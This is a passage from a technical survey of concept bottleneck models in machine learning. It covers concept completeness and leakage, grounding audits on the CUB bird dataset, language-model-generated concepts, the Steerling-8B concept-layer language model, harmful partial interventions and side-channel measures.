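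A list of concepts is complete if, once we know the concepts, the image doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and it is hard to predict which concepts a future task will need.

The 112 voted bird labels give each species its own pattern, so a model that predicted them all perfectly could name every species. Accuracy fell as Espinosa Zarlenga removed concepts from the list. It fell more for independently trained models than for jointly trained ones, whose scores can carry information about the species that the concept names don't express (concept leakage).

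The limit looks much lower with the crowd workers' original labels, which record what each worker reported seeing in a particular photograph. Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers on these labels alone, and the best identified only 37.5% of the birds. Better labels might raise this figure, since some of the errors come from the workers. Still, an accuracy of 80% on CUB does not prove that the named concepts alone can identify 80% of the birds.

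### Giving each concept more room

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, represent each concept with a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single score. For "curved beak", the network produces one embedding for a curved beak and another for a beak that is not curved. It mixes the two according to the predicted probability that the beak is curved, then passes the mixture to f. A person can intervene by setting the probability to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two embeddings.

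Two photographs can have the same probability, 0.8, for "curved beak" but different embeddings, so f can distinguish species even when the listed concepts are not enough to do so. This removes much of the limit on accuracy but makes the model harder to read. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct the predictions of concept embedding models from the probabilities that a user sees, because some of the information about the species was only in the embeddings.

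### Letting a language model propose the concepts

Other methods use more concepts and avoid labelling by hand. A language model generates descriptions of each class from its name, and these serve as the concepts. An image-text model, such as CLIP, then scores how well each concept matches an image. CLIP learned from pictures and text to place both in the same space, so a photograph of a curved beak lands near the words "curved beak".

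*Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* gives a compact formula for such a classifier. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) writes the prediction as

h(x) = f(g(V(x), E))

where V(x) is the image's position in this space, E holds the positions of all the concepts, and g measures how similar the image is to each of them. Nobody has to label individual photographs, so adding 100 concepts costs very little.

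These models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks in their developers' own tests, according to Espinosa Zarlenga. They also depend on concepts that people can put into words and that the image-text model can recognize, which is a serious limitation for a rare disease or an unusual type of scan.

Li and Huai (2026) write in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that earlier methods treat all of a language model's labels as equally reliable. Their method estimates each label's uncertainty and accounts for it during training.

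A more basic problem is that some of these models can make predictions without using the meaning of their concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many recent models use one linear step from image features to concepts and another from concepts to classes, which together amount to a single linear step.

For example, suppose an image has two features, a and b, and the concept scores are a + b and a − b. If f adds twice the first score to the second, the result is 3a + b. With other weights, f can produce any combination of a and b, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. Linear models of this kind still correctly classified over 85% of the images in ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

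To fix this, they put a small neural network with a nonlinear function between the image features and the concept scores, so that the two steps can no longer be combined into one. The choice of concepts then affects accuracy, but this does not guarantee that each score responds to what its name describes.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a list of concepts before training. They convert an image's concept scores into shares p₁, …, p_k that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. Four concepts with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59, while four equal shares give 1.39. A lower average across images suggests that a few concepts stand out in each one. They make the same calculation for each class, because a concept can be clearly visible without helping to tell classes apart.

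### Learning from an opaque teacher

To narrow the remaining gap, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, described in the previous section. The teacher is a linear classifier that uses all the image features. The student's final layer takes only the concept scores as input, and a penalty keeps its coefficients sparse.

They report that this narrows the accuracy gap without adding any unnamed units to the bottleneck. The teacher can help the student use its concept scores better, but it cannot supply information the scores lack. The teacher is also a modest standard, because a deep network trained fully on the task might be more accurate than a linear classifier on fixed features.

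Some other models close the gap by adding unnamed units, which let information reach the prediction without passing through the named concepts. The concepts then explain only part of the prediction.

### Text classifiers with a concept layer

Concept layers can also work on text. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added one to RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification. Their method has five steps:

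1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. This takes one query per class.
2. A smaller model turns each text and each concept into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists becomes the concept score.
3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
4. The language model and its concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
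5. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept layer.

The second step saves much of the labelling. DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, has 560,000 training texts, and Sun and colleagues used 476 concepts for it. Asking a language model about every pair of text and concept would take over 266 million queries. In their tests, labelling 1,000 texts with an 8-billion-parameter language model took 8.8 hours, while scoring the largest datasets by similarity took about 1.6 hours.

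The table shows accuracy on new texts. The second column is for a classifier that uses a language model's labels for 1,000 texts per dataset, based on two earlier methods.

| Dataset | Language model's labels | Similarity scores | Corrected scores | Black-box RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 92.7% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.3% | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.7% | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
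| DBpedia | 98.4% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With corrected scores, the concept model came within 0.6 percentage points of the black box on every dataset and beat it on two, while the uncorrected version was 0.9 to 5 points behind. In Sun and colleagues' results, the uncorrected version did worse than the one with a language model's labels on three of the four datasets, although they write that it significantly outperforms it.

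There is some reason to doubt the correction because it uses the outcome to change the concept labels. Suppose a positive review praises the food but complains about the prices. "Overpriced" is on the negative list, so the correction sets its score to zero even though the complaint is in the text. The concept layer then learns partly whether a review is positive and partly whether it mentions high prices. The correction may remove real errors in the similarity scores, but at least some of the gain could come from leaking the outcome into the labels.

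The concept layer makes the classifier easy to edit. Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. Another language model judged that 79% of those reviews described something as overpriced.

### Generating text through concepts

Generating text is harder than classifying it because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed units beside the concept layer of Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. The concepts were the dataset's classes, such as the four news topics. Training penalised the unnamed units whenever a classifier could recover the concept from them, to stop them from duplicating the concepts.

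This penalty made the concepts much more useful for controlling the text. When the researchers turned up the unit for one news topic, 85% of the resulting texts were about that topic, compared with 52% without the penalty.

The concept model's text was somewhat less natural on three of the four datasets, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. On Yelp reviews, perplexity was 13.0 for the concept model and 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because perplexity can reach about 500 for text that isn't fluent. But four topics can explain only a small part of why the model chose one word over another.

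### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

The company Guide Labs tried a far longer list. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, is a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report, describes how the company produced the labels:

1. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, which gave about 14 million different tags.
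2. An algorithm grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. Guide Labs discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts, and then labelled about 11 billion passages.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, and the rest describe features such as tone. In a blind test of 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of each concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The labels for individual passages were less convincing. A language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

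Just before Steerling predicts a word, it divides its internal state into three parts: the named concepts, about 100,000 concepts that it discovered in training, and a remainder. The score for each possible word is the exact sum of the contributions from these three parts. For example, a score of 5 might consist of 3 from named concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contributions to the model's predictions. This figure includes the discovered concepts, which nobody named in advance. Removing the non-concept part from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Guide Labs trained a version without that part, performance dropped enough that the company kept it.

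The technical report compares Steerling with open models of similar size from 2023 to 2025, all of which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
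| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Guide Labs concludes that making the model interpretable did not reduce its capability. These results cannot establish that, because the models differ in training data and computation as well as in the concept layer. Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek also depends on the school maths benchmark, which Guide Labs targeted with extra training data. On the other six benchmarks, Steerling averages about 53%, compared with 54% for Llama 2 and 55% for DeepSeek.

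A better test is to train similar models with and without the concept layer. Guide Labs did this with smaller models and found that the layer reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction did not grow with the amount of computation. If this holds for large models, models with concept layers lose much less performance than the weight-sparse transformers described earlier. However, the largest of these paired runs used about 250 times less computation than Steerling, and the comparison does not include a full-sized model without the concept layer.

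The two approaches also explain different things. Gao and colleagues traced circuits through a sparse network, whereas Steerling's exact sum covers only the last step, after an ordinary, opaque transformer has determined how active each concept is.

Guide Labs also tested whether people could steer the model by strengthening a concept while it wrote. A language model rated the texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and, separately, for quality. After training designed to make steering work better, the average scores were 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead, which Guide Labs tested on an earlier version of the model, scored lower for the concept (0.91) but higher for quality (1.59).

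## Do the concept scores mean what their names say?

The concept models in the previous section came close to black boxes in accuracy. That helps the case for readable models only if a score named "red wing" reflects whether the wing is red. On CUB, the bird dataset that most of this research uses, it often doesn't. The scores carry information about the species that the concept names don't express, and many depend on the wrong part of the bird. Both faults can make a person's corrections backfire, although there is a serious argument that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs some of the extra species information. In some tests, models with meaningless concepts were almost as accurate as models with real ones.

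### How a score can carry extra information

Suppose that two equally common species always have red wings. A network gives "red wing" a score of 0.83 in photographs of the first species and 0.81 in photographs of the second. A person would read both scores as "probably red". But the final classifier can use the formula

500 × (red wing − 0.82)

where a positive total means the first species. The totals are 5 and −5, which correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. Because of this concept leakage, the model tells the species apart almost perfectly, using a concept that they share.

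Leakage can also make a correct intervention cause a wrong prediction. If a birdwatcher sees that a bird of the second species has a red wing and raises the score from 0.81 to 1, the total becomes 90 and the model confidently predicts the first species.

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Espinosa Zarlenga uses it to define leakage about the outcome Y as

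I(Ĉⱼ; Y) > I(Cⱼ; Y)

where Cⱼ is the true label of concept j and Ĉⱼ is the model's representation of it. In the example, the true label gives 0 bits of information about the species, because both have red wings. The score gives 1 bit, which is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely species. A score can also leak information about another concept, for instance by rising slightly whenever the beak is curved.

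Mutual information is hard to estimate when there are many continuous scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a more practical test, which compares a linear classifier trained on the true concept labels with one trained on the predicted scores. If the one trained on scores predicts the outcome better, the scores carry information that the labels lack. Errors in the labels can produce the same gap, so a positive result needs further investigation.

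### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained models on the knee X-rays from the previous section, but gave each model only one of the ten concepts. The jointly trained models predicted the arthritis grade with errors of 0.44 to 0.50. Models given a radiologist's true rating of the same concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The predicted concept can only be more useful than the true rating if it contains information beyond the concept itself.

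Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, saliency methods have faults.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that training the concepts separately from the outcome did not stop the concept scores from carrying other information about the outcome. Their task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer for both concepts was always "no" and could not help with the task. A classifier that used the predicted scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

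The reason is that the score depends on how much an image looks like a 4, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and position along that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) proposed passing only yes-or-no concepts to the final classifier. In the red-wing example, 0.83 and 0.81 would both become "yes", so the classifier could not use the difference between them. These models tended to be less accurate, which Havasi and colleagues attributed to incomplete concept lists and to predicting each concept in isolation. A network that scores "fur" and "scales" separately cannot express that an animal never has both. They therefore added some unnamed concepts and had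 the network predict concepts one after another, using its earlier answers.

### Where accuracy on CUB comes from

CUB's standard class-level labels agree with crowd workers' labels for individual photographs on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and the best classifier given the workers' labels named only 37.5% of the birds correctly. Widely used models exceed 70%. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of models trained on CUB, in which a joint bottleneck model reached 72.6% and a concept embedding model 76.9%.

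Workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement between the two sets of labels. Agreement rose to just 84% when the researchers kept only the labels that workers were sure about. In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, a worker saw a concept that the majority vote had ruled out for the species. This can happen when only the males of a species have it.

Both models matched the class-level labels about 95% of the time. A network that judged each photograph by what it shows should match them less often, so the high rate suggests that the models recognise the species and infer its typical concepts. But the workers' mistakes account for part of the 18% disagreement, so nobody knows exactly how often a careful observer would match the labels.

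For similar reasons, 37.5% is a reference point, not a strict ceiling. Saralajew and colleagues note that the workers sometimes marked parts that were out of view, and that a yes-or-no label for "yellow breast" loses the difference between a faint tint and a bright patch, which a network can legitimately use. A third reason is that the training set has only about 24 photographs per species, so some of the classifier's errors are probably estimation error.

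The researchers checked whether the visible scores were enough to reproduce the models' predictions. A linear classifier fitted to the concept embedding model's scores alone was 69.7% accurate, about seven points below the model itself. A classifier fitted to the embeddings reached 75.0%, recovering most of the difference. When they trained the model on the workers' labels instead, the accuracy gap between the model and the classifier fitted to its scores grew to 15 points.

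### Four ways for species information to enter the scores

Even a model that uses nothing but its scores can put species information into them. Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that allow this:

- Each feature can depend on the whole image. The network can then score "red wing" from the head, the posture or the background. The stricter alternative is BagNet, a network whose features each depend on one small patch.
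- All the concepts can share one set of features, which encourages them to rise and fall together. The alternative computes separate features for each concept.
- Scores can depend on magnitude. A score is usually ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ, where g is the network's list of features for the image, w is the concept's list of weights, and θ is the angle between them. Increasing the length of g makes every score more extreme, even if the image matches no concept more closely. The alternative uses only cos θ.
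- Joint training can push the scores towards whatever separates the species. The alternative trains them on the concept labels alone.

To test these choices, the researchers trained several versions of one model on class-level labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to the finished concept scores, so species information could reach the prediction only through them.

| Area each feature depends on | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
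|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | separate | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole image | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | separate | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | separate | joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | separate | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | separate | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |

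Restricting the features to local patches had the largest effect, cutting species accuracy from 72% to 43%. Joint training raised it back to 55% but made the concept scores much less accurate, as one would expect if training had made them encode the species rather than the named concepts.

There is less evidence on the other two choices. Sharing features lowered species accuracy, apparently because the concepts then competed for the same features. Every version in the table used cos θ, so the table doesn't show the effect of magnitude. In a separate experiment on a standard model, magnitude accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores, and removing it cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

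Leakage does not explain all of the fall from 72% to 43%. A small patch can't show a bird's size or shape, and concept accuracy fell too. BagNet also differs from the original network in other ways, so Saralajew and colleagues do not treat the results as an exact breakdown. They note that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference point, but the two models learned from different labels. When trained on the workers' labels, the same restricted model reached only 25%.

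### Does the score depend on the right part of the bird?

A concept score is grounded if it responds to the evidence a person would use. Local patches make this easy to check, because the researchers can trace each score to the patch that produced it. They counted how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct body part.

With class-level labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts, but for only 21% of wing concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model usually relied on the head. Every photograph of a species has the same class-level labels, and the head is distinctive, so a network can learn to identify the species from its head and predict the species' standard label for the tail.

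Training on the workers' labels made this shortcut less useful. The figure rose to 46% for body concepts and 39% for wings, but fell to 59% for heads. It reached only 8% for tails. A stricter test measured how often the patch was closer to the correct part than to another part with the same kind of attribute. This happened 57% of the time with the workers' labels and 52% with class-level labels, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

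The researchers then blurred the relevant part of the bird, a test that also works for models without local patches. As controls, they blurred random areas and unrelated parts. The local model's scores run from −1 to 1 and the concept embedding model's from 0 to 1, so the drops are comparable only within a column:

| After blurring the relevant part | Local model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
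| Average drop in the concept score | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Extra drop compared with a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Extra drop compared with an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted species changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

Blurring a part often changed the species that the concept embedding model predicted but barely changed the score for that part's concept, so comparing the scores before and after would not explain the new prediction. The local model's scores changed much more, but mostly when the head was blurred. Blurring the head lowered the scores by 0.755 on average, and blurring other parts lowered them by 0.135.

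### Why yes-or-no scores are not a cure

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the information in the decimals, but with class-level labels the answers can still identify the species. Eight yes-or-no answers allow 256 patterns, more than enough for the 200 species in CUB, and CUB models give 112 answers. A network that recognises a species from its head can output the whole pattern for that species, which the final classifier then maps to the species.

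Saralajew and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With class-level labels, species could be predicted from the concept embedding model's scores with 69.7% accuracy before rounding and 69.5% after. For the joint bottleneck model, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 68.5%. With the workers' labels, which vary between photographs of the same species, rounding lowered accuracy by 13 points for the concept embedding model and 5 points for the bottleneck model. So rounding removes some leakage when the labels describe individual images, but it does not make the network base its wing scores on the wing.

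### Models with meaningless concepts

In one experiment described in the previous section, random strings and terms from Roman law worked well as concepts for classifying photographs. If accuracy came from the meaning of the concepts, using nonsense should have ruined it. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) also uses random phrases of one to five words as a baseline.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied models that add a concept layer to an ordinary network after it has been trained. They filled the layer with random numbers, so each "concept" was an arbitrary mixture of the network's features. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, accuracy rose towards the original network's as they added random concepts. Models with the same number of real concepts were only slightly more accurate.

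The final classifier can combine the scores to recover the network's original features, as in the linear example in the previous section. If the features vary in only m independent directions, m random mixtures are usually enough to recover them exactly. The features of trained networks tend to vary in far fewer directions than there are features, so a modest number of concepts can be enough.

A better test is to replace the final classifier with the correct rule. The rule works only if the scores mean what their names say, whereas a learned classifier can adapt to whatever the scores contain. Schmalwasser and colleagues ran this test on artificial images of single objects, such as a red striped square, where shape, colour and texture determine the class. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

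| Concept labels used in training | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but for very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

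The last three rows use labels from image models rather than from people. The learned classifier's accuracy is similar across all six versions, so it doesn't show that some worked worse than others. Grounding DINO, which detects objects from a text description, rarely recognised these shapes. Its 85% concept accuracy probably comes mostly from answering "no" to concepts that are usually absent.

Random errors did little damage because they cancel out over many images, but systematic errors do not. If a labelling model marks "boat" wherever there is water, the network will learn to score water as "boat". These artificial shapes are unusually hard for models trained on natural photographs, so labels for ordinary photographs are probably better.

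Schmalwasser and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that doesn't require concept labels for the task images. If a simple classifier can easily tell the images used to teach the concepts from the task images, the concept scores will probably not transfer. In their tests, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual errors.

### Using fewer concepts

Recovering the original features takes many concepts, so one remedy is to limit how many the final classifier can use. *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced a limit on the number per class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) refined this limit by counting how many concepts it takes to reach 95% of the total contribution to a prediction. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the first three make up 96%, so the count is three.

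Limiting the number of concepts per prediction does not ensure that the scores mean what their names say. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names in the VLG-CBM method with random words and trained it on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. The resulting model came close to the black box's accuracy of 76.7% while using only one or two concepts per prediction. This happened because the method first assigns each concept to certain species, then looks for it only in photographs of those species. If "teapot" is assigned only to cardinals, learning to predict "teapot" is almost the same as learning to recognize cardinals.

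Once the researchers looked for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped for both real and random words, and the real words did slightly better when the model used few concepts. De Santis and colleagues' own method finds patterns that a black-box model already uses, then has a language model name them and label images for them. This method clearly beat random words with three to five concepts per prediction, but did about as well as them with ten or more.

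This gives a fairer estimate of what readable concepts cost. The table limits each model to about five concepts per prediction. LF-CBM is an older method that takes its concepts from a language model:

| Dataset | Black box | De Santis and colleagues | LF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 58.1% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | 79.4% | 72.8% | 61.4% |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

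The gap is 3 to 7 points for the newer method and 14 to 19 for the older one. These figures may be too favourable to the concept models, since random words still did far better than chance under the same limit. De Santis and colleagues also point out that nobody has a systematic way to check whether a network learned each concept as intended.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argued in June 2026 that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. When the concept list is incomplete, as in the earlier reptile example, removing leakage makes the model less accurate without making its explanations more complete, because the list still lacks the concept that matters.

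On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Let X be the image, C the true concept labels and R the extra information in the model's representation. Sufficiency requires that

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

so R holds everything in the image that helps to predict the outcome once the concepts are known. Localisation requires that

I(Y; C̄ⱼ | Rⱼ, Ĉ₋ⱼ) ≈ I(Y; Cⱼ | C₋ⱼ)

Here C̄ⱼ is the part of concept j's representation that a person changes in an intervention, Rⱼ is the rest, and the subscript −j means all the other concepts. The model's information about "red wing" should be in the number that the birdwatcher edits, and the extra information should be somewhere else.

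The scores of 0.83 and 0.81 break the second condition, because the birdwatcher's correction overwrites the clue to the species. If the network stored this information in a separate number, the birdwatcher could set "red wing" to 1 without losing the clue.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding a term to the training objective that measures the loss on the outcome after every concept has been set to its true value. In a test on CUB, a model trained this way with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. Simulated corrections also improved its accuracy more. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well.

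The two models also relied on similar concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were on the same concepts in both. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.5, and the model with unnamed units shared only 2.0 when trained without the added term.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can be both accurate and correctable, but it is less convincing as a defence of the model's explanations. A person can recalculate the independent bottleneck's prediction from its 22 scores and find out why it was wrong, but with 500 unnamed units, the same calculation includes numbers that nobody can interpret.

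### When corrections make predictions worse

Espinosa Zarlenga says that the two conditions do not guarantee useful corrections, because these also depend on how the final classifier uses the representation. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, a team that includes Espinosa Zarlenga, proved how badly things can go. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

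η(S) = (average loss after correcting S) − (average loss before)

For any amount of harm, there is a case where localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, and correcting the concepts does at least that much harm. This can happen because a correction changes the concept score but leaves the extra information unchanged. That combination may never have appeared in the final classifier's training data, and neither condition limits how the classifier responds to it.

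A constructed case doesn't show how often this happens, so Verghese and colleagues also measured harm on CUB. They made 80 lists of 50 concepts each and trained models with unnamed units on each list. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting them one at a time matters because a birdwatcher would usually correct only a few of the 50 scores.

Without Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the term, correcting them all lowered the loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction sequences, the loss was above its starting value at some point.

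Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any single correction that increases the loss. If the loss goes from 0.50 to 0.55, then to 0.45 and 0.40, the corrections reduce it overall, but the first one raises it by 0.05, and the new penalty applies to that increase. With both terms, the share of sequences with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

The percentages make the problem sound larger than it was on average, because a sequence counts as harmful even if the loss rises by a tiny amount. The average worst increase was 0.0054 with the first term alone and 0.0004 with both. But a correction that barely changes the average over many photographs could still ruin the prediction for one bird. Harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what determines the species, which is the situation the defence of leakage is meant for.

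### Do the conditions ensure grounding?

Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but say researchers need to know where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Their audit also shows a weakness in the two conditions, which compare a model with its concept labels but not with the visible evidence.

A model could identify the species from the head alone and output that species' standard pattern of 112 labels. Those labels determine the species, so extra information can add nothing, and sufficiency holds. If the scores match the labels, localisation holds too. But the tail score is not based on the tail. When the model mistakes one species for another, it outputs the wrong species' whole pattern, and correcting the tail score leaves the rest of that pattern in place.

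The concept embedding model in the audit is a partial test of this. Its training included random interventions, which Espinosa Zarlenga regards as an approximate way to encourage benign leakage. Its scores still hardly changed when the researchers blurred the relevant part, so training the model to accept corrections evidently did not make it rely on that part.

Labels that describe individual images would help with grounding, and a more complete list of concepts would reduce the need for leakage. The knee X-ray dataset comes closer to having both. Radiologists rated each X-ray separately, and when Margeloiu and colleagues gave a model all ten true ratings, its error in the arthritis grade was only 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the joint model, which had to predict the ratings. With a list this complete, most of the joint model's error comes from recognising the findings in the image, and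 a radiologist can correct the mistaken ratings one by one.

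## How much stays unexplained when a readable part is joined to an opaque one?

In the models described in the previous section, extra information got into the concept scores by accident. Other models include an opaque component by design, usually to recover accuracy that a readable model would lose. These hybrids are only partly interpretable, so we need to know what share of their output a person can follow.

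How much stays unexplained depends on how the two parts are joined. Some models send easy cases to simple rules and the rest to a black box. On several tabular datasets, the rules have handled 70 to 80% of cases with little or no loss of accuracy. Concept models with an unreadable side channel can match the accuracy of black boxes, but they rely heavily on that channel unless their training discourages it. When a network adjusts a scientific equation, the equation's parameters can lose their physical meaning. Adding rules to a network has improved its predictions slightly without making it easier to read.

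### Switching off a side channel

A side channel lets information reach the prediction without passing through the named concepts. Suppose the hospital's X-ray model scores two concepts, "fluid around the lung" and "shadow in the lower lobe", and also computes 20 unnamed numbers from the image. If the final classifier uses all 22 values, the 20 unnamed numbers are a side channel. The embeddings in a concept embedding model also act as a side channel.

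Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write all models of this kind in one form:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

Here x is the image, c the concepts, z the content of the side channel and y the outcome, and the sum runs over all values of c and z. They switch off the side channel by replacing p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image. In the hospital's model, this could mean fixing the 20 unnamed numbers at their training averages. Two X-rays can then get different predictions only if their concepts differ.

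The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of cases in which the model predicts the same class with the side channel on and off. If 870 of 1,000 X-rays keep their prediction, the score is 87%. Debot and Marra give an example in which 1,000 test cases are enough to estimate the score to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, but the formula they use gives a margin of about 4.3 points.

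The score is easy to understand, and a user can run both modes on a single X-ray to find out whether the side channel changed the prediction. But the score compares only the predicted classes. If the side channel raises a patient's risk from 55% to 95%, the prediction is "yes" in both modes and the case counts as independent. The score can also be misleading for rare outcomes. If the model predicts "yes" for 5% of patients with the side channel on and for nobody with it off, the score is 95%, although every "yes" depends on the side channel.

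A high score also does not make the final classifier readable. Debot and Marra distinguish between whether the values entering the final step are meaningful and whether the formula combining them is readable. A neural network that uses only named concepts has meaningful inputs, but its formula is opaque. A linear formula that puts all its weight on one unnamed number is easy to read but explains nothing. The score measures only how meaningful the inputs are, and it is valid only if the concept scores mean what their names say.

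### Penalising the side channel

Debot and Marra also use the idea behind the score during training, by penalizing any difference between the probabilities the model gives with the side channel on and off. An adjustable weight sets the strength of the penalty, so a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up.

The test used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The models predicted labels such as "young" from concepts such as "grey hair", which are not enough to determine the label. Without the penalty, the most accurate models relied heavily on their side channels. In the model with a linear final step, many of the largest weights were on unnamed numbers. With the penalty, most of the weight moved to named concepts, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

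The 0.19-point loss is a favourable figure because the researchers picked the most accurate of several penalised versions. A stronger penalty makes the model rely less on its side channel but reduces accuracy further. The penalty also made models respond more to corrections of their concepts, as expected when predictions depend more on those concepts.

A second task was to add two handwritten digits, where the concepts were the digits in each image. These concepts determine the sum completely, yet models trained only for accuracy still used their side channels. With the penalty, models whose final step was a neural network stayed accurate without using the side channel. Models with a linear final step were accurate only when they used it.

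The linear models failed for the same reason as in the staircase light example. They treat each possible sum as a separate yes/no question. For a sum of 7, the answer should be "yes" for the pairs (0, 7) and (1, 6) but "no" for (0, 6) and (1, 7), and no linear rule can get all four right. A side channel can supply the missing combinations of digits, but not in a form a person can read. When Debot and Marra supplied a rule-based model with rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent of its side channel. A more expressive readable component can therefore remove the need for an opaque one.

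### Letting a correction reach the unnamed part

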